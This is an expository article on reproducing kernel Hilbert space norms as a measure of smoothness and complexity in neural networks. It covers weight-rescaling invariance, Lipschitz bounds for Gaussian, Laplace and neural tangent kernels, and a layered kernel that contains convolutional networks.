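# RKHS norms as a measure of smoothness and complexity in neural networks

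## Kernels, function spaces and the RKHS norm

A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is a space of functions built from a kernel, a rule for scoring how similar two inputs are. Every function in the space has a length, called its RKHS norm. The norm is large when the function takes large values or changes a lot between inputs that are similar under the kernel. Statisticians have used it for decades to fit smooth curves to data. Bietti and Mairal (2017) proposed it as a measure of complexity for deep neural networks in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*.

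A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to their labels. Large networks usually have more weights than examples and can fit the same examples in many different ways. In *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*, Bernstein (2023) asks which of these fits should generalise best, meaning do best on inputs outside the training set, and why. Label noise is error in the labels, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to make the network's answer wrong. Generalisation and the effects of label noise and adversarial perturbations all depend on the function the network computes, so a useful measure of complexity should depend on that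 function too.

### Why the size of the weights misleads

The size of the weights is the easiest thing to measure. Weight decay, a common training penalty, adds the sum of their squares to the training error. But this sum can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

A network with one input and one hidden neuron computes f(x) = a·relu(wx), where relu(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The weights (a, w) = (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (1000, 0.001) all give f(x) = relu(x); for example, 10·relu(0.1x) = relu(x). Their sums of squares are 2, 100.01 and just over a million. Since the three networks compute the same function, they generalise equally well and are equally easy to attack.

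In *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks*, Rannen Triki, Berman and Blaschko (2017) draw the general conclusion that the norm of the weights is not a norm of the function, because weights with different norms can produce the same function. They also note that the two norms scale differently. Doubling every weight in a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms doubles the weight norm but multiplies the output, and therefore any norm of the function, by 2 to the power L.

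The defect also affects theory built on weights. PAC-Bayes bounds, which are guarantees about error on new data, apply to networks drawn at random from a distribution over weights. They weaken as that distribution moves away from one fixed before training. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, use the same one-neuron network to show that rescaling can make this distance arbitrarily large without changing the predictor. They then searched for the rescaling that gave the best bound for networks trained on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The distance term typically shrank about fourfold and the bound about twofold, which was enough to make some meaningless bounds (a guaranteed error rate above 100%) informative. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) describes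 a similar problem for bounds on how far apart the outputs of two networks can be. If such a bound uses the ordinary distance between their weights, rescaling one network can make it arbitrarily loose.

Some quantities computed from weights avoid this problem. The product |a|·|w| equals 1 in all three versions of the example. Another option is the smallest sum of squares over all weights that compute the function, which here is 2. The RKHS norm can also be defined as a minimum over representations, but those representations are linear, which makes the mathematics much easier.

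### Kernels and feature maps

A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, x′) of two inputs that is positive definite, meaning that for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative. Two standard examples are the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), and the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/h). Both equal 1 when the inputs coincide and fall towards 0 as the inputs move apart. The bandwidths γ and h set the distance over which the kernels fall.

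Positive definiteness comes from inner products. Suppose a map Φ sends each input to a vector in a Hilbert space, which is a complete vector space, possibly infinite-dimensional, with an inner product that defines lengths and angles. If K(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩, then the sum above is the squared length of the vector c₁Φ(x₁) + … + cₙΦ(xₙ), so it cannot be negative. Conversely, every kernel has such a map, called a feature map.

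Once Φ has mapped the inputs to vectors, the simplest functions on them are linear, f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ for a fixed vector w. The RKHS of the kernel is the set of all these functions. They are linear in Φ(x) but can be highly nonlinear in x. For example, if Φ(x) = (x, x²), the RKHS contains every function w₁x + w₂x².

The RKHS norm of f is the length of the shortest vector that represents it:

‖f‖ = min { ‖w‖ : f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ for every x }.

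The norm is defined as a minimum because several vectors can represent the same function. For example, with the redundant feature map Φ(x) = (x, x), the vectors (2, 0), (1, 1) and (101, −99) all represent the function 2x. The shortest vector that does so is (1, 1), so the norm is √2. Each of the others is (1, 1) plus a vector perpendicular to every Φ(x), which has no effect on the function. Taking the minimum avoids the problem with weights because the norm doesn't depend on which vector is used to represent the function.

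The word "reproducing" refers to a property of the kernel itself. Fix one argument of K at x and let the other vary. The result, written K(·, x), is a function in the RKHS, and for every f in the space

⟨f, K(·, x)⟩ = f(x).

The inner product of f with K(·, x) is therefore f(x), and K(·, x) can serve as the feature vector of x. It follows that |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖·√K(x, x), so two functions that are close in norm are close at each point. It also follows that the change in f between two inputs is at most ‖f‖ times the distance between their feature vectors. By the Moore–Aronszajn theorem, each kernel has exactly one RKHS, so choosing a kernel also determines a space of functions and its norm.

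For some functions the norm is easy to calculate. As Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, set out, every member of an RKHS is either a weighted sum of kernel functions or a limit of such sums. If f = α₁K(·, x₁) + … + αₙK(·, xₙ), expanding the inner product of f with itself gives

‖f‖² = αᵀKα,

where α is the column of coefficients and K, without arguments, is the n-by-n matrix of the values K(xᵢ, xⱼ).

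### Smoothness relative to a kernel

A second formula for the norm shows why it has to do with smoothness. On a closed and bounded region, Mercer's theorem splits a continuous kernel into a sum,

K(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′).

The φᵢ (eigenfunctions) are mutually orthogonal functions with mean square 1, and the λᵢ (eigenvalues) are positive numbers that shrink towards zero if there are infinitely many of them. One can read a feature map straight off the sum: the i-th feature of x is √λᵢ·φᵢ(x). Now write a function as f = Σᵢ cᵢφᵢ. To produce the term cᵢφᵢ from a feature that carries the factor √λᵢ, the representing vector needs the entry cᵢ/√λᵢ. Squaring and adding the entries gives

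‖f‖² = Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ.

A component of a given size adds more to the RKHS norm when its eigenvalue is small, because its feature is then small and needs a large weight to reach that size.

With many common kernels, the features with the smallest eigenvalues are the ones that vary fastest. Kanagawa and colleagues study a family of periodic kernels on the interval from 0 to 1, indexed by a whole number s, whose eigenfunctions are a constant and sine and cosine waves. A wave with m full cycles has eigenvalue m⁻²ˢ, so a wave of unit mean square has squared RKHS norm m²ˢ. A one-cycle wave therefore has squared norm 1 for any s, while a ten-cycle wave has squared norm 100 for s = 1 and 10,000 for s = 2. The L² norm, which depends only on a function's average squared value, is the same for all these waves, however fast they vary.

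The formula depends on the kernel's eigenvalues, though, not on frequency itself. A kernel with large eigenvalues on high-frequency waves would give those waves small norms. "Smooth" therefore always means smooth relative to the chosen kernel, and the choice can matter a great deal, as the Gaussian and Laplace kernels show. Both depend only on the difference x − x′. For such kernels on the whole of d-dimensional space, the formula can be written with Fourier transforms. Up to a constant, ‖f‖² is the integral over all frequencies ω of |f̂(ω)|² divided by the kernel's Fourier transform at ω. The results for the two kernels differ as follows.

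| Kernel | Factor multiplying \|f̂(ω)\|² in the squared norm | Functions with finite norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | exp(γ²‖ω‖²/4), up to a constant | Only infinitely differentiable functions, and not all of those |
| Laplace | (1/h² + ‖ω‖²) to the power (d+1)/2, up to a constant | Functions with square-integrable derivatives up to order (d+1)/2 |

Consider a tent on the real line, a function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, comes down again the same way, and is zero elsewhere. It has corners, but its slope is square-integrable, so its norm under the Laplace kernel is finite. Under the Gaussian kernel the tent is not in the space at all, and its norm is in effect infinite. The Laplace kernel is not lenient in every setting, however. Its requirement grows with the number of inputs: a function of 99 variables needs square-integrable derivatives up to order 50. (These are weak derivatives,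 which an integral identity defines and which tolerate isolated corners.)

The RKHS norm also depends on the kernel's bandwidth and scale. Widening a Gaussian kernel makes the norm penalize high frequencies more heavily, and multiplying any kernel by 4 halves every norm without changing which functions belong to the space. Saying that a network has RKHS norm 50 therefore means little without specifying the kernel.

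### Fitting data with the smallest norm

Kernel methods use the norm to choose among functions that fit the data. In the usual form, one looks for the f that minimises the error on n training examples plus a penalty proportional to ‖f‖². The search runs over a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, but the representer theorem reduces it to n numbers. *Understanding neural networks with reproducing kernel Banach spaces* (2021) gives a version for convex losses: the minimiser exists, is unique, and has the form

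f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ).

Any candidate f is the sum of a linear combination of K(·, x₁), …, K(·, xₙ) and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, the remainder is zero at every training input, so it does not affect the fit. A nonzero remainder would only increase the norm, so the minimiser's remainder is zero.

In the limiting case the function has to match every label exactly. The function of smallest norm that does so is the minimum-norm interpolant. Its coefficients must satisfy Kα = y, where y is the column of labels, so α = K⁻¹y whenever the matrix K has an inverse. Putting this into αᵀKα gives the squared norm

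‖f‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y.

Bernstein proves that no other function that fits the data has a smaller norm than f. If g also fits the data, then g − f vanishes at the training inputs and is perpendicular to f, so ‖g‖² = ‖f‖² + ‖g − f‖². Computing f requires inverting an n-by-n matrix, which takes time that grows roughly as the cube of the number of examples, n.

The quantity yᵀK⁻¹y measures how well the labels agree with the kernel's idea of similarity. Suppose two inputs are very similar, with K(x₁, x₁) = K(x₂, x₂) = 1 and K(x₁, x₂) = 0.9. If both labels are +1, the squared norm of the interpolant is 2/1.9, or about 1.05. If one label is +1 and the other −1, it is 2/0.1 = 20. If the similarity increases to 0.99, the second figure rises to 200 while the first barely changes. Noisy labels tend to increase the norm because they can give similar inputs opposite labels in this way.

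There is also a direct link to prediction. Suppose the labels are the exact values of some true function f* in the RKHS. Kanagawa and colleagues show that the interpolant's error at a new input x is at most

‖f*‖ · √(K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)),

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs. The square root depends only on where the inputs lie, and it shrinks as training inputs fill in around x. The labels enter through ‖f*‖ alone. So for kernel methods with clean data, a target of small norm really is easier to learn. The guarantee assumes that the kernel suits the target, and if f* lies outside the space it gives nothing.

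### The proposal for deep networks

A deep network has no built-in kernel, and its training does not normally involve an RKHS norm. Bietti and Mairal defined a kernel with a layered structure like that of a convolutional network, the standard design for images, and showed that its RKHS contains a class of such networks. Each network in this class therefore has an RKHS norm, which Bietti and Mairal called "a canonical measure of model complexity".

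They made two claims for the RKHS norm. The first is that a network with a small norm is stable, because it gives similar outputs for inputs with similar feature vectors, and their feature map changes little when an image is shifted or slightly deformed. The second is that, among networks that classify the training examples with the same confidence, one with a smaller norm has a better guarantee of generalising to new examples. Together, the claims tie stability and generalisation, which researchers often study separately, to a single number. They also imply that a task becomes harder to learn when nearly identical images have different labels, since only a function with a large norm can separate them.

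The result covers networks that use a smoothed version of ReLU rather than the usual ReLU, which has a corner and so falls outside these spaces. Bietti and Mairal also noted that adversarial perturbations easily fool ordinary trained networks, and took this as a sign that the norms of these networks may be quite large.

The norm is also hard to compute. Rannen Triki and colleagues proved that computing any norm of the function is NP-hard for relu networks of depth four or more, so no efficient method works in all cases unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere exactly when no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Only the zero function has norm zero, so computing the norm would determine whether the formula can be satisfied. This result concerns exact values in the worst case and does not rule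 out estimates. In *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2018) cannot compute the RKHS norm of a deep convolutional network, so they use upper and lower bounds on it.

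## How the norm bounds the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs. For a smooth function of one variable, it is the steepest slope. If a classifier has Lipschitz constant 20, moving any input by 0.01 in any direction changes the output by at most 0.2. The constant limits how much an adversarial perturbation of a given size can change the output. For some kernels, though not all, the RKHS norm is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

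### From feature vectors to inputs

With K(·, x) as the feature vector Φ(x), the reproducing property gives

f(x) − f(x′) = ⟨f, Φ(x) − Φ(x′)⟩.

An inner product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), which yields the bound mentioned in the previous section:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖.

The last factor depends only on the kernel. Expanding its square gives

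‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² = K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′).

Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, points out that the RKHS norm is therefore a Lipschitz constant for every kernel if the distance between inputs is measured in feature space. This is true even when the inputs have no distance of their own. Robustness, though, usually concerns the ordinary distance between inputs, such as the size of the pixel differences between two images. Bounding the Lipschitz constant in that distance requires a limit on how much the feature map stretches it. If ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ is at most C‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs, then the Lipschitz constant of f is at most C‖f‖. When C = 1, the feature map does not expand distances, and the norm itself is the bound.

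The limit on stretching is also necessary, by a short argument in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019). For any inputs x and x′ with different feature vectors, let f be Φ(x) − Φ(x′) divided by its length. Then f has norm 1, and f(x) − f(x′) equals the distance between the two feature vectors. So if Φ stretches the distance between some pair of inputs a thousandfold, some function of norm 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1,000. If the stretching has no limit, no constant multiple of the norm bounds the Lipschitz constant.

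### Kernels that do not expand distances

The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²) equals 1 when the inputs coincide, so for inputs a distance d apart, the squared distance between their features is 2 − 2exp(−d²/γ²). Since eᵘ ≥ 1 + u for every u, this squared distance is at most 2d²/γ². The feature map therefore stretches distances by a factor of at most √2/γ, and does not expand them when the bandwidth γ is √2 or more. In *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels*, Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that √2/γ is the map's exact Lipschitz constant. Halving the bandwidth doubles this constant, so the same RKHS norm gives a weaker bound on a function's Lipschitz constant when the kernel is narrower.

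The linear bound is loose for distant inputs. Bernstein keeps the exact expression, which shows that f changes by at most √2‖f‖, however far apart the inputs are.

Bietti and Mairal build their layered kernel for convolutional networks from a different family, the homogeneous dot-product kernels

K(z, z′) = ‖z‖ ‖z′‖ κ(u),

where u is the cosine of the angle between z and z′, and κ is a power series with non-negative coefficients and κ(1) = 1. For these kernels, it is enough that κ′(1), the slope of κ at 1, is at most 1. Because the coefficients are non-negative, κ is nowhere steeper between −1 and 1 than it is at 1, so κ(u) is at least 1 − κ′(1)(1 − u). Putting this into the squared feature distance and rearranging gives

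‖Φ(z) − Φ(z′)‖² ≤ (1 − κ′(1)) (‖z‖ − ‖z′‖)² + κ′(1) ‖z − z′‖².

The lengths of two vectors differ by at most the distance between them, so when κ′(1) ≤ 1, the right-hand side is at most ‖z − z′‖² and the map does not expand distances. When κ′(1) > 1, the first term is zero or negative, so the map stretches distances by a factor of at most √κ′(1).

In a layered kernel, these factors multiply. If every layer had κ′(1) = 4, each could double distances, and ten layers could stretch them by a factor of 1,024. Bietti and Mairal avoid this by requiring κ′(1) = 1 at every layer. The function κ(u) = exp(u − 1) meets this condition, and on vectors of length 1 it gives a Gaussian kernel with γ = √2.

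### Two points with opposite labels

A training set of two points on a line, labeled +1 at 0 and −1 at t > 0, shows how much the kernel matters. Let r = K(0, t), and suppose K(0, 0) = K(t, t) = 1. As in the earlier example of two similar inputs, the minimum-norm interpolant has squared norm 2/(1 − r). Any function that fits both labels falls by 2 over a distance t, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 2/t. The table compares 2/t with the norm under the Gaussian kernel exp(−t²/2), whose feature map does not expand distances, and under the Laplace kernel exp(−|t|).

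| Distance t | Slope needed, 2/t | Gaussian norm | Laplace norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 20.0 | 4.58 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 200 | 14.2 |

The Gaussian norm stays just above the required slope, although the gap at t = 0.1 and 0.01 is too small to show at this rounding. The norm is also close to the interpolant's true Lipschitz constant. At t = 1, the interpolant is steepest halfway between the points, where its slope is about 2.24, and the norm is 2.25. The Laplace norm does not bound the slope, since it is below the required slope in every row, and the gap grows as the points get closer.

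The difference comes from how the two kernels behave near zero. The Gaussian kernel is rounded there, at about 1 − t²/2, while the Laplace kernel has a corner, at about 1 − |t|. The squared distance between two feature vectors is 2 − 2r, where r is the kernel value, so for small t it is about t² under the Gaussian kernel and 2|t| under the Laplace kernel. At t = 0.1, the feature vectors are about 0.1 apart under the Gaussian kernel and 0.44 apart under the Laplace kernel.

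On the real line, the squared norm for the kernel exp(−|t|) is half the integral of f² + f′², so it depends on the total squared slope and not on the steepest slope. At t = 0.1, the interpolant has a slope of about 20 over a length of 0.1, which adds ½ × 400 × 0.1 = 20 to the squared norm, nearly all of its total of 21. A slope of 200 over a length of 0.001 would add the same amount, so a function can have a very steep slope without a large norm if the steep section is short enough.

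The Gaussian kernel controls slope, but its functions cannot turn sharply, so the interpolant for t = 0.1 overshoots the labels, reaching about +12 on one side of the pair and −12 on the other before it decays. The Laplace interpolant stays between −1 and 1.

### Which kernels guarantee Lipschitz functions

A function is Hölder continuous with exponent a if its change between two inputs is at most a constant times the distance between them raised to the power a. Exponent 1 is the Lipschitz case. Exponent 1/2 gives a much weaker guarantee for close inputs, because the square root of a small distance is much larger than the distance itself. For example, the square root of 0.0001 is 0.01.

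Fiedler asked how the continuity of a kernel carries over to the functions in its RKHS, and found that half the exponent can be lost. If the values of K are Hölder continuous in each argument with exponent a and constant L, then every f in the space is Hölder continuous with exponent a/2 and constant √(2L)·‖f‖. A kernel whose values are Lipschitz may therefore guarantee only exponent 1/2 for its functions. The Laplace kernel is an example. Its values have Lipschitz constant 1, and the resulting guarantee is

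|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ √2 · ‖f‖ · √|x − x′|.

For the two points at t = 0.1, the bound allows a change of 2.05 and the actual change is 2, so the bound can be improved only slightly.

Fiedler also proved that if a kernel is bounded and every function in its RKHS has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the function's RKHS norm, then the kernel's values must be Lipschitz. Lipschitz values are therefore necessary for this guarantee, but not sufficient. The term "Lipschitz kernel" can mislead here, because *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) reserves it for a kernel whose feature map is Lipschitz. This stronger condition does make every function in the RKHS Lipschitz.

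Fiedler builds kernels that meet the stronger condition by averaging over many features. Let K(x, x′) be the average of φ(ω, x)φ(ω, x′) over a random quantity ω. If every feature φ(ω, ·) has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, then every f in the RKHS has a Lipschitz constant of at most L‖f‖. Reverdi and colleagues allow the features to have different constants, even arbitrarily large ones, provided that the mean of the squared constants is finite.

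This covers infinitely wide two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, since each feature is then a neuron σ(w·x + b) with random weights w and bias b. For ReLU neurons with normally distributed weights of standard deviation s and biases distributed symmetrically around zero, Reverdi and colleagues calculate that the exact constant is s/√2. A standard Lipschitz bound for multilayer networks gives s, which is about 40% too large.

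The Gaussian kernel's feature map is Lipschitz, but the Laplace kernel's is not. Any continuous kernel that depends only on x − x′ is an average of cosine waves with random frequencies, and a wave's steepest slope is proportional to its frequency. Reverdi and colleagues prove that the feature map is Lipschitz exactly when the mean squared frequency is finite. The Gaussian kernel's frequencies have a normal distribution, so their mean square is finite. The Laplace kernel's frequencies have a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the mean square is infinite. The Matérn kernels, a family with a smoothness parameter ν that includes the Laplace kernel at ν = 1/2, meet the condition only when ν is greater than 1.

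Real networks have finitely many neurons, and nobody has proved that the Lipschitz constant of a finite random feature map approaches the exact value as the width grows. Reverdi and colleagues tested this for inputs between −1 and 1, drawing 3,000 random feature maps at each width for each of three kernels. The gap between the 90th percentile of the estimated constants and the exact value shrank towards zero for all three kernels as the width grew. This supports the conjecture, but only for one-dimensional inputs.

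### The neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is formed by inner products of a network's gradients with respect to its weights. It describes the training of very wide networks under certain conditions and is the kernel most closely linked to ordinary training. Bietti and Mairal prove that, for two-layer ReLU networks, its RKHS norm does not bound the Lipschitz constant. Even among inputs of length 1, the feature map can increase the distance between two inputs by an arbitrarily large factor, so the RKHS contains functions of norm 1 with arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants.

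The first-layer gradients prevent this NTK's feature map from being Lipschitz. For unit-length inputs, the NTK is κ(u) = uκ₀(u) + κ₁(u), where κ₀ comes from the gradients with respect to the first-layer weights and κ₁ from those with respect to the last-layer weights. Since κ₁′(1) = 1, a kernel that uses only the last layer does not expand distances. The first-layer gradients, however, contain the derivative of the ReLU, which jumps from 0 to 1. For two inputs at an angle θ, a random neuron is on for one and off for the other with probability θ/π. The squared feature distance under κ₀ is therefore 2θ/π, whereas a Lipschitz feature map would require it to be at most proportional to θ². The Laplace kernel's feature map is not Lipschitz for the same reason.

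A Hölder-type guarantee with exponent 1/2 survives:

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ √(min(‖x‖, ‖x′‖) · ‖x − x′‖) + 2‖x − x′‖.

For inputs of length 1 that are 0.01 apart, the right-hand side is 0.12, which is twelve times the bound for a map that does not expand distances. At a distance of 0.0001, it is about a hundred times the bound for such a map.

Bietti and Mairal also show that the problem disappears, at least for inputs of length 1, if a sufficiently smooth activation function replaces the ReLU. But the NTK's RKHS approximates Lipschitz functions better than the last-layer kernel's RKHS does, because it contains rougher functions. They caution that a finite-width network does not belong to the RKHS of the limiting kernel, so even the weaker guarantee may not hold for it, particularly away from the training data.

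### Why a small Lipschitz constant does not imply a small norm

The norm bounds the Lipschitz constant from above, but a small Lipschitz constant does not imply a small norm. A constant function has Lipschitz constant 0, yet the RKHS of the Gaussian kernel contains no constant function except zero, so the norm of f(x) = 1 is in effect infinite. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) extends this known result to a much larger class of kernels.

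Adding 1 to the kernel easily repairs this example. It puts the constants in the space, with f(x) = 1 having norm 1, and leaves every feature distance unchanged because the added terms cancel. Polynomials are a harder case. *Bumps and polynomials in RKHSs of translation-invariant kernels* (2021) shows that if the Fourier transform of a translation-invariant kernel falls at least exponentially fast, as the Gaussian's does, the RKHS contains no nonzero polynomials, even on a bounded region. For these kernels, f(x) = x therefore has infinite norm even though its slope is 1 everywhere.

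The mismatch between the norm and the Lipschitz constant also appears among functions of finite norm. It therefore can't be dismissed on the grounds that such functions can approximate f(x) = x as closely as one likes on a bounded interval. For example, the periodic kernel with s = 2 from the previous section has a Lipschitz feature map. Under this kernel, a wave with m cycles and mean square 1 has norm m². Dividing the wave by m reduces its norm to m and makes its steepest slope about 8.9, whatever m is. With 100 cycles, the scaled wave is only 0.014 high and has norm 100.

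The gap between the RKHS norm and the Lipschitz constant tends to widen with the number of input dimensions, because many RKHS norms are finite only for functions with more derivatives as the dimension grows. For the two-layer ReLU NTK on the unit sphere in p dimensions, Bietti and Mairal guarantee a finite norm for even functions (f(−x) = f(x)) with bounded derivatives up to order p/2, whereas a Lipschitz function need not have derivatives beyond the first. They also bound the error in approximating an even Lipschitz function by a function of limited norm. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving that bound requires a norm 16 times as large when p = 10 and about 560 trillion times as large when p = 100. These are worst-case guarantees, and a particular function may be far easier to approximate.

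An unstable function must have a large norm, though a function with a large norm may still be stable. For example, under a kernel that does not expand distances, if a perturbation of length 0.1 changes the output by 2, the norm must be at least 20. Bietti and Mairal therefore reasoned validly when they took adversarial examples as a sign that trained networks have large norms.

### Global and local stability

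A function is globally stable if its output changes by a bounded amount everywhere in input space, and locally stable if this holds near the training data. The RKHS norm gives a global guarantee because the inequality uses the same ‖f‖ for every pair of inputs.

A global guarantee is useful when the location of the next input or attack is unknown. Suppose a classifier uses the sign of f and classifies an input correctly with margin m, defined as the label times the output. If the feature map does not expand distances, no perturbation shorter than m/‖f‖ can change the decision. In the two-point example with the Gaussian kernel and t = 0.1, the margin is 1 and this safe radius is 0.05, almost exactly the distance to the point where f changes sign. At t = 1, the radius is 0.44 and the true distance is 0.5. The Laplace kernel's weaker inequality gives a radius of m²/(2‖f‖²), which shrinks much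 faster as the norm grows. With margin 1 and norm 100, it is 0.00005 instead of 0.01.

The drawback is that the region where the function is steepest limits the guarantee everywhere else. A training set might contain thousands of well-separated examples and one pair, 0.1 apart, with opposite labels, perhaps because one was mislabelled. Under a kernel that does not expand distances, any function that fits them all has a norm of at least 20. The safe radius that the norm guarantees for an example with margin 1 is then at most 0.05, even far from the pair, where the function may be almost flat. For example, the Gaussian interpolant of such a pair alone has a slope of about 0.002 five units away.

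The Lipschitz constant also depends on how steep the function is where there are no data. A classifier might be flat across each of two classes and switch from −1 to +1 in an empty gap 0.1 wide between them. No perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the classification of an input 0.5 from the gap, but the slope of 20 in the gap limits the input's guaranteed radius to 0.05.

Fiedler allows the kernel's constant to vary from place to place, which can tighten the inequality in some regions, but the factor ‖f‖ stays the same everywhere. According to Fiedler, it is an open question how far such bounds typically exceed the true Lipschitz constants. A local measure, such as the size of the gradient at the training inputs, is unaffected by steep regions far from the data, but it gives no guarantee for inputs in those regions.

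## Placing a convolutional network inside an RKHS

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer slides small filters over the image, applies an activation function such as ReLU to the results, and then combines neighbouring values (pooling). This produces one grid of numbers per filter, called a channel, and the next layer treats the stack of channels as its input image. Such a network has an RKHS norm only if it belongs to the RKHS of some kernel on images. Bietti and Mairal build a kernel for this purpose by carrying out the network's steps in feature space.

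### Earlier constructions

Zhang, Lee and Jordan (2015), in *ℓ₁-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time*, study fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from the whole layer below. They start from the kernel 1/(2 − ⟨x, x′⟩) for inputs of length at most 1, and build the kernel for each further layer by replacing ⟨x, x′⟩ with the previous kernel's value. The final kernel's RKHS contains all networks of that depth with bounded weights and a smooth enough activation. Given enough data, a kernel method that searches this space can therefore predict almost as well as the best such network.

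Zhang, Liang and Wainwright (2016), in *Convexified Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks with one convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10, their method misclassified 23.6% of test images, compared with 34.1% for an ordinary ReLU network of the same depth. For deeper networks, they offered a heuristic that trains one layer at a time, but no supporting theory. They also describe a result by Daniely and co-authors that a convolutional network with random weights can extract features as powerful as those of kernel methods.

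Mairal, Koniusz and colleagues introduced the layered kernel for images in *Convolutional Kernel Networks* (2014). They approximated its infinitely long feature vectors with finite ones learned without labels. In *End-to-End Kernel Learning with Supervised Convolutional Kernel Networks* (2016), Mairal used labels to train the approximation. Bietti and Mairal study the exact kernel behind these models and ask which ordinary networks its RKHS contains.

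### The kernel, layer by layer

An input image x₀ has a vector at each position, for example three colour values. Layer k turns the map x₍ₖ₋₁₎ into a new map xₖ in three steps.

Patch extraction collects the vectors in a small window around each position into one long vector, the patch. The squared length of a patch is the average of the squared lengths of the vectors in its window, rather than their sum, so this step leaves the total squared length of the map unchanged.

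Kernel mapping replaces each patch z with its feature vector φ(z) under one of the homogeneous dot-product kernels from the previous section, ‖z‖‖z′‖κ(u), with κ(1) = κ′(1) = 1. The feature vector has the same norm as the patch, and the mapping does not expand distances. This step takes the place of the filters and the activation function but has no trained weights.

Pooling then averages the feature vectors around each position, using Gaussian weights of width sₖ. The widths usually grow exponentially from layer to layer, so later maps describe larger regions of the image in less positional detail.

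After n layers, the kernel compares two images by taking the inner product of their final maps at each position and adding up the results:

K(x, x′) = ∫ ⟨xₙ(u), x′ₙ(u)⟩ du.

The final map xₙ serves as the feature vector Φ(x), and the RKHS consists of the functions f(x) = ⟨w, xₙ⟩, where w has a vector for each position. Since no step expands distances, neither does the whole feature map, so the RKHS norm of f bounds its Lipschitz constant.

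The effect of stacking layers is easiest to see on an image with a single pixel, where patches and pooling do nothing. With κ(u) = exp(u − 1), the inner product of two perpendicular inputs of length 1 rises from 0 to exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 after one layer, exp(0.37 − 1) ≈ 0.53 after two and 0.63 after three. The distance between their feature vectors falls from 1.41 to 1.12, 0.97 and 0.86.

Pooling blurs each map but in principle loses no information. Bietti and Mairal prove that each map can be reconstructed from the next one, even if the next one keeps only some positions, as long as the gaps between those positions are no wider than a patch. However, the reconstruction must undo a Gaussian blur, which can be numerically unstable.

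### When a neuron belongs to the RKHS

A neuron with filter g normally computes σ(⟨g, z⟩) from a patch z, where σ is the activation function. Bietti and Mairal work with a rescaled version,

f(z) = ‖z‖ σ(⟨g, z⟩/‖z‖),

whose output doubles when the patch doubles. For ReLU the two versions are identical, because ReLU itself has this property.

The activation lemma states when such a neuron lies in the RKHS of its layer. Write both functions as power series, σ(u) = Σⱼ aⱼuʲ and κ(u) = Σⱼ bⱼuʲ, with no term in σ that is missing from κ, and define

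C²(λ²) = Σⱼ (aⱼ²/bⱼ) λ²ʲ.

If C²(‖g‖²) is finite, the neuron is in the RKHS and its squared norm is at most C²(‖g‖²).

The proof constructs a vector that represents the neuron. For patches of length 1, the features can be all products of j coordinates of z, for every j, each multiplied by √bⱼ. The power ⟨g, z⟩ʲ is the inner product of the j-fold products of g with those of z. Since the features carry the factor √bⱼ, the vector produces the term aⱼ⟨g, z⟩ʲ if its entries are the j-fold products of g multiplied by aⱼ/√bⱼ. These entries have squared length (aⱼ²/bⱼ)‖g‖²ʲ, and summing over j gives C²(‖g‖²). The same reasoning gave the formula Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ in the first section, with eigenfunctions in place of powers of ⟨g, z⟩. Here C²(‖g‖²) is only an upper bound on the squared norm, because a shorter vector might represent the same function.

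The coefficients bⱼ determine how smooth σ has to be. For the inverse polynomial kernel, κ(u) = 1/(2 − u), they halve with each degree, so 1/b₁₀ is 2,048. For κ(u) = exp(u − 1), which is a Gaussian kernel on vectors of length 1, they fall factorially and 1/b₁₀ is nearly 10 million. The second kernel therefore requires the high-degree coefficients of σ to shrink much faster. Polynomials and the sine function are smooth enough for both kernels.

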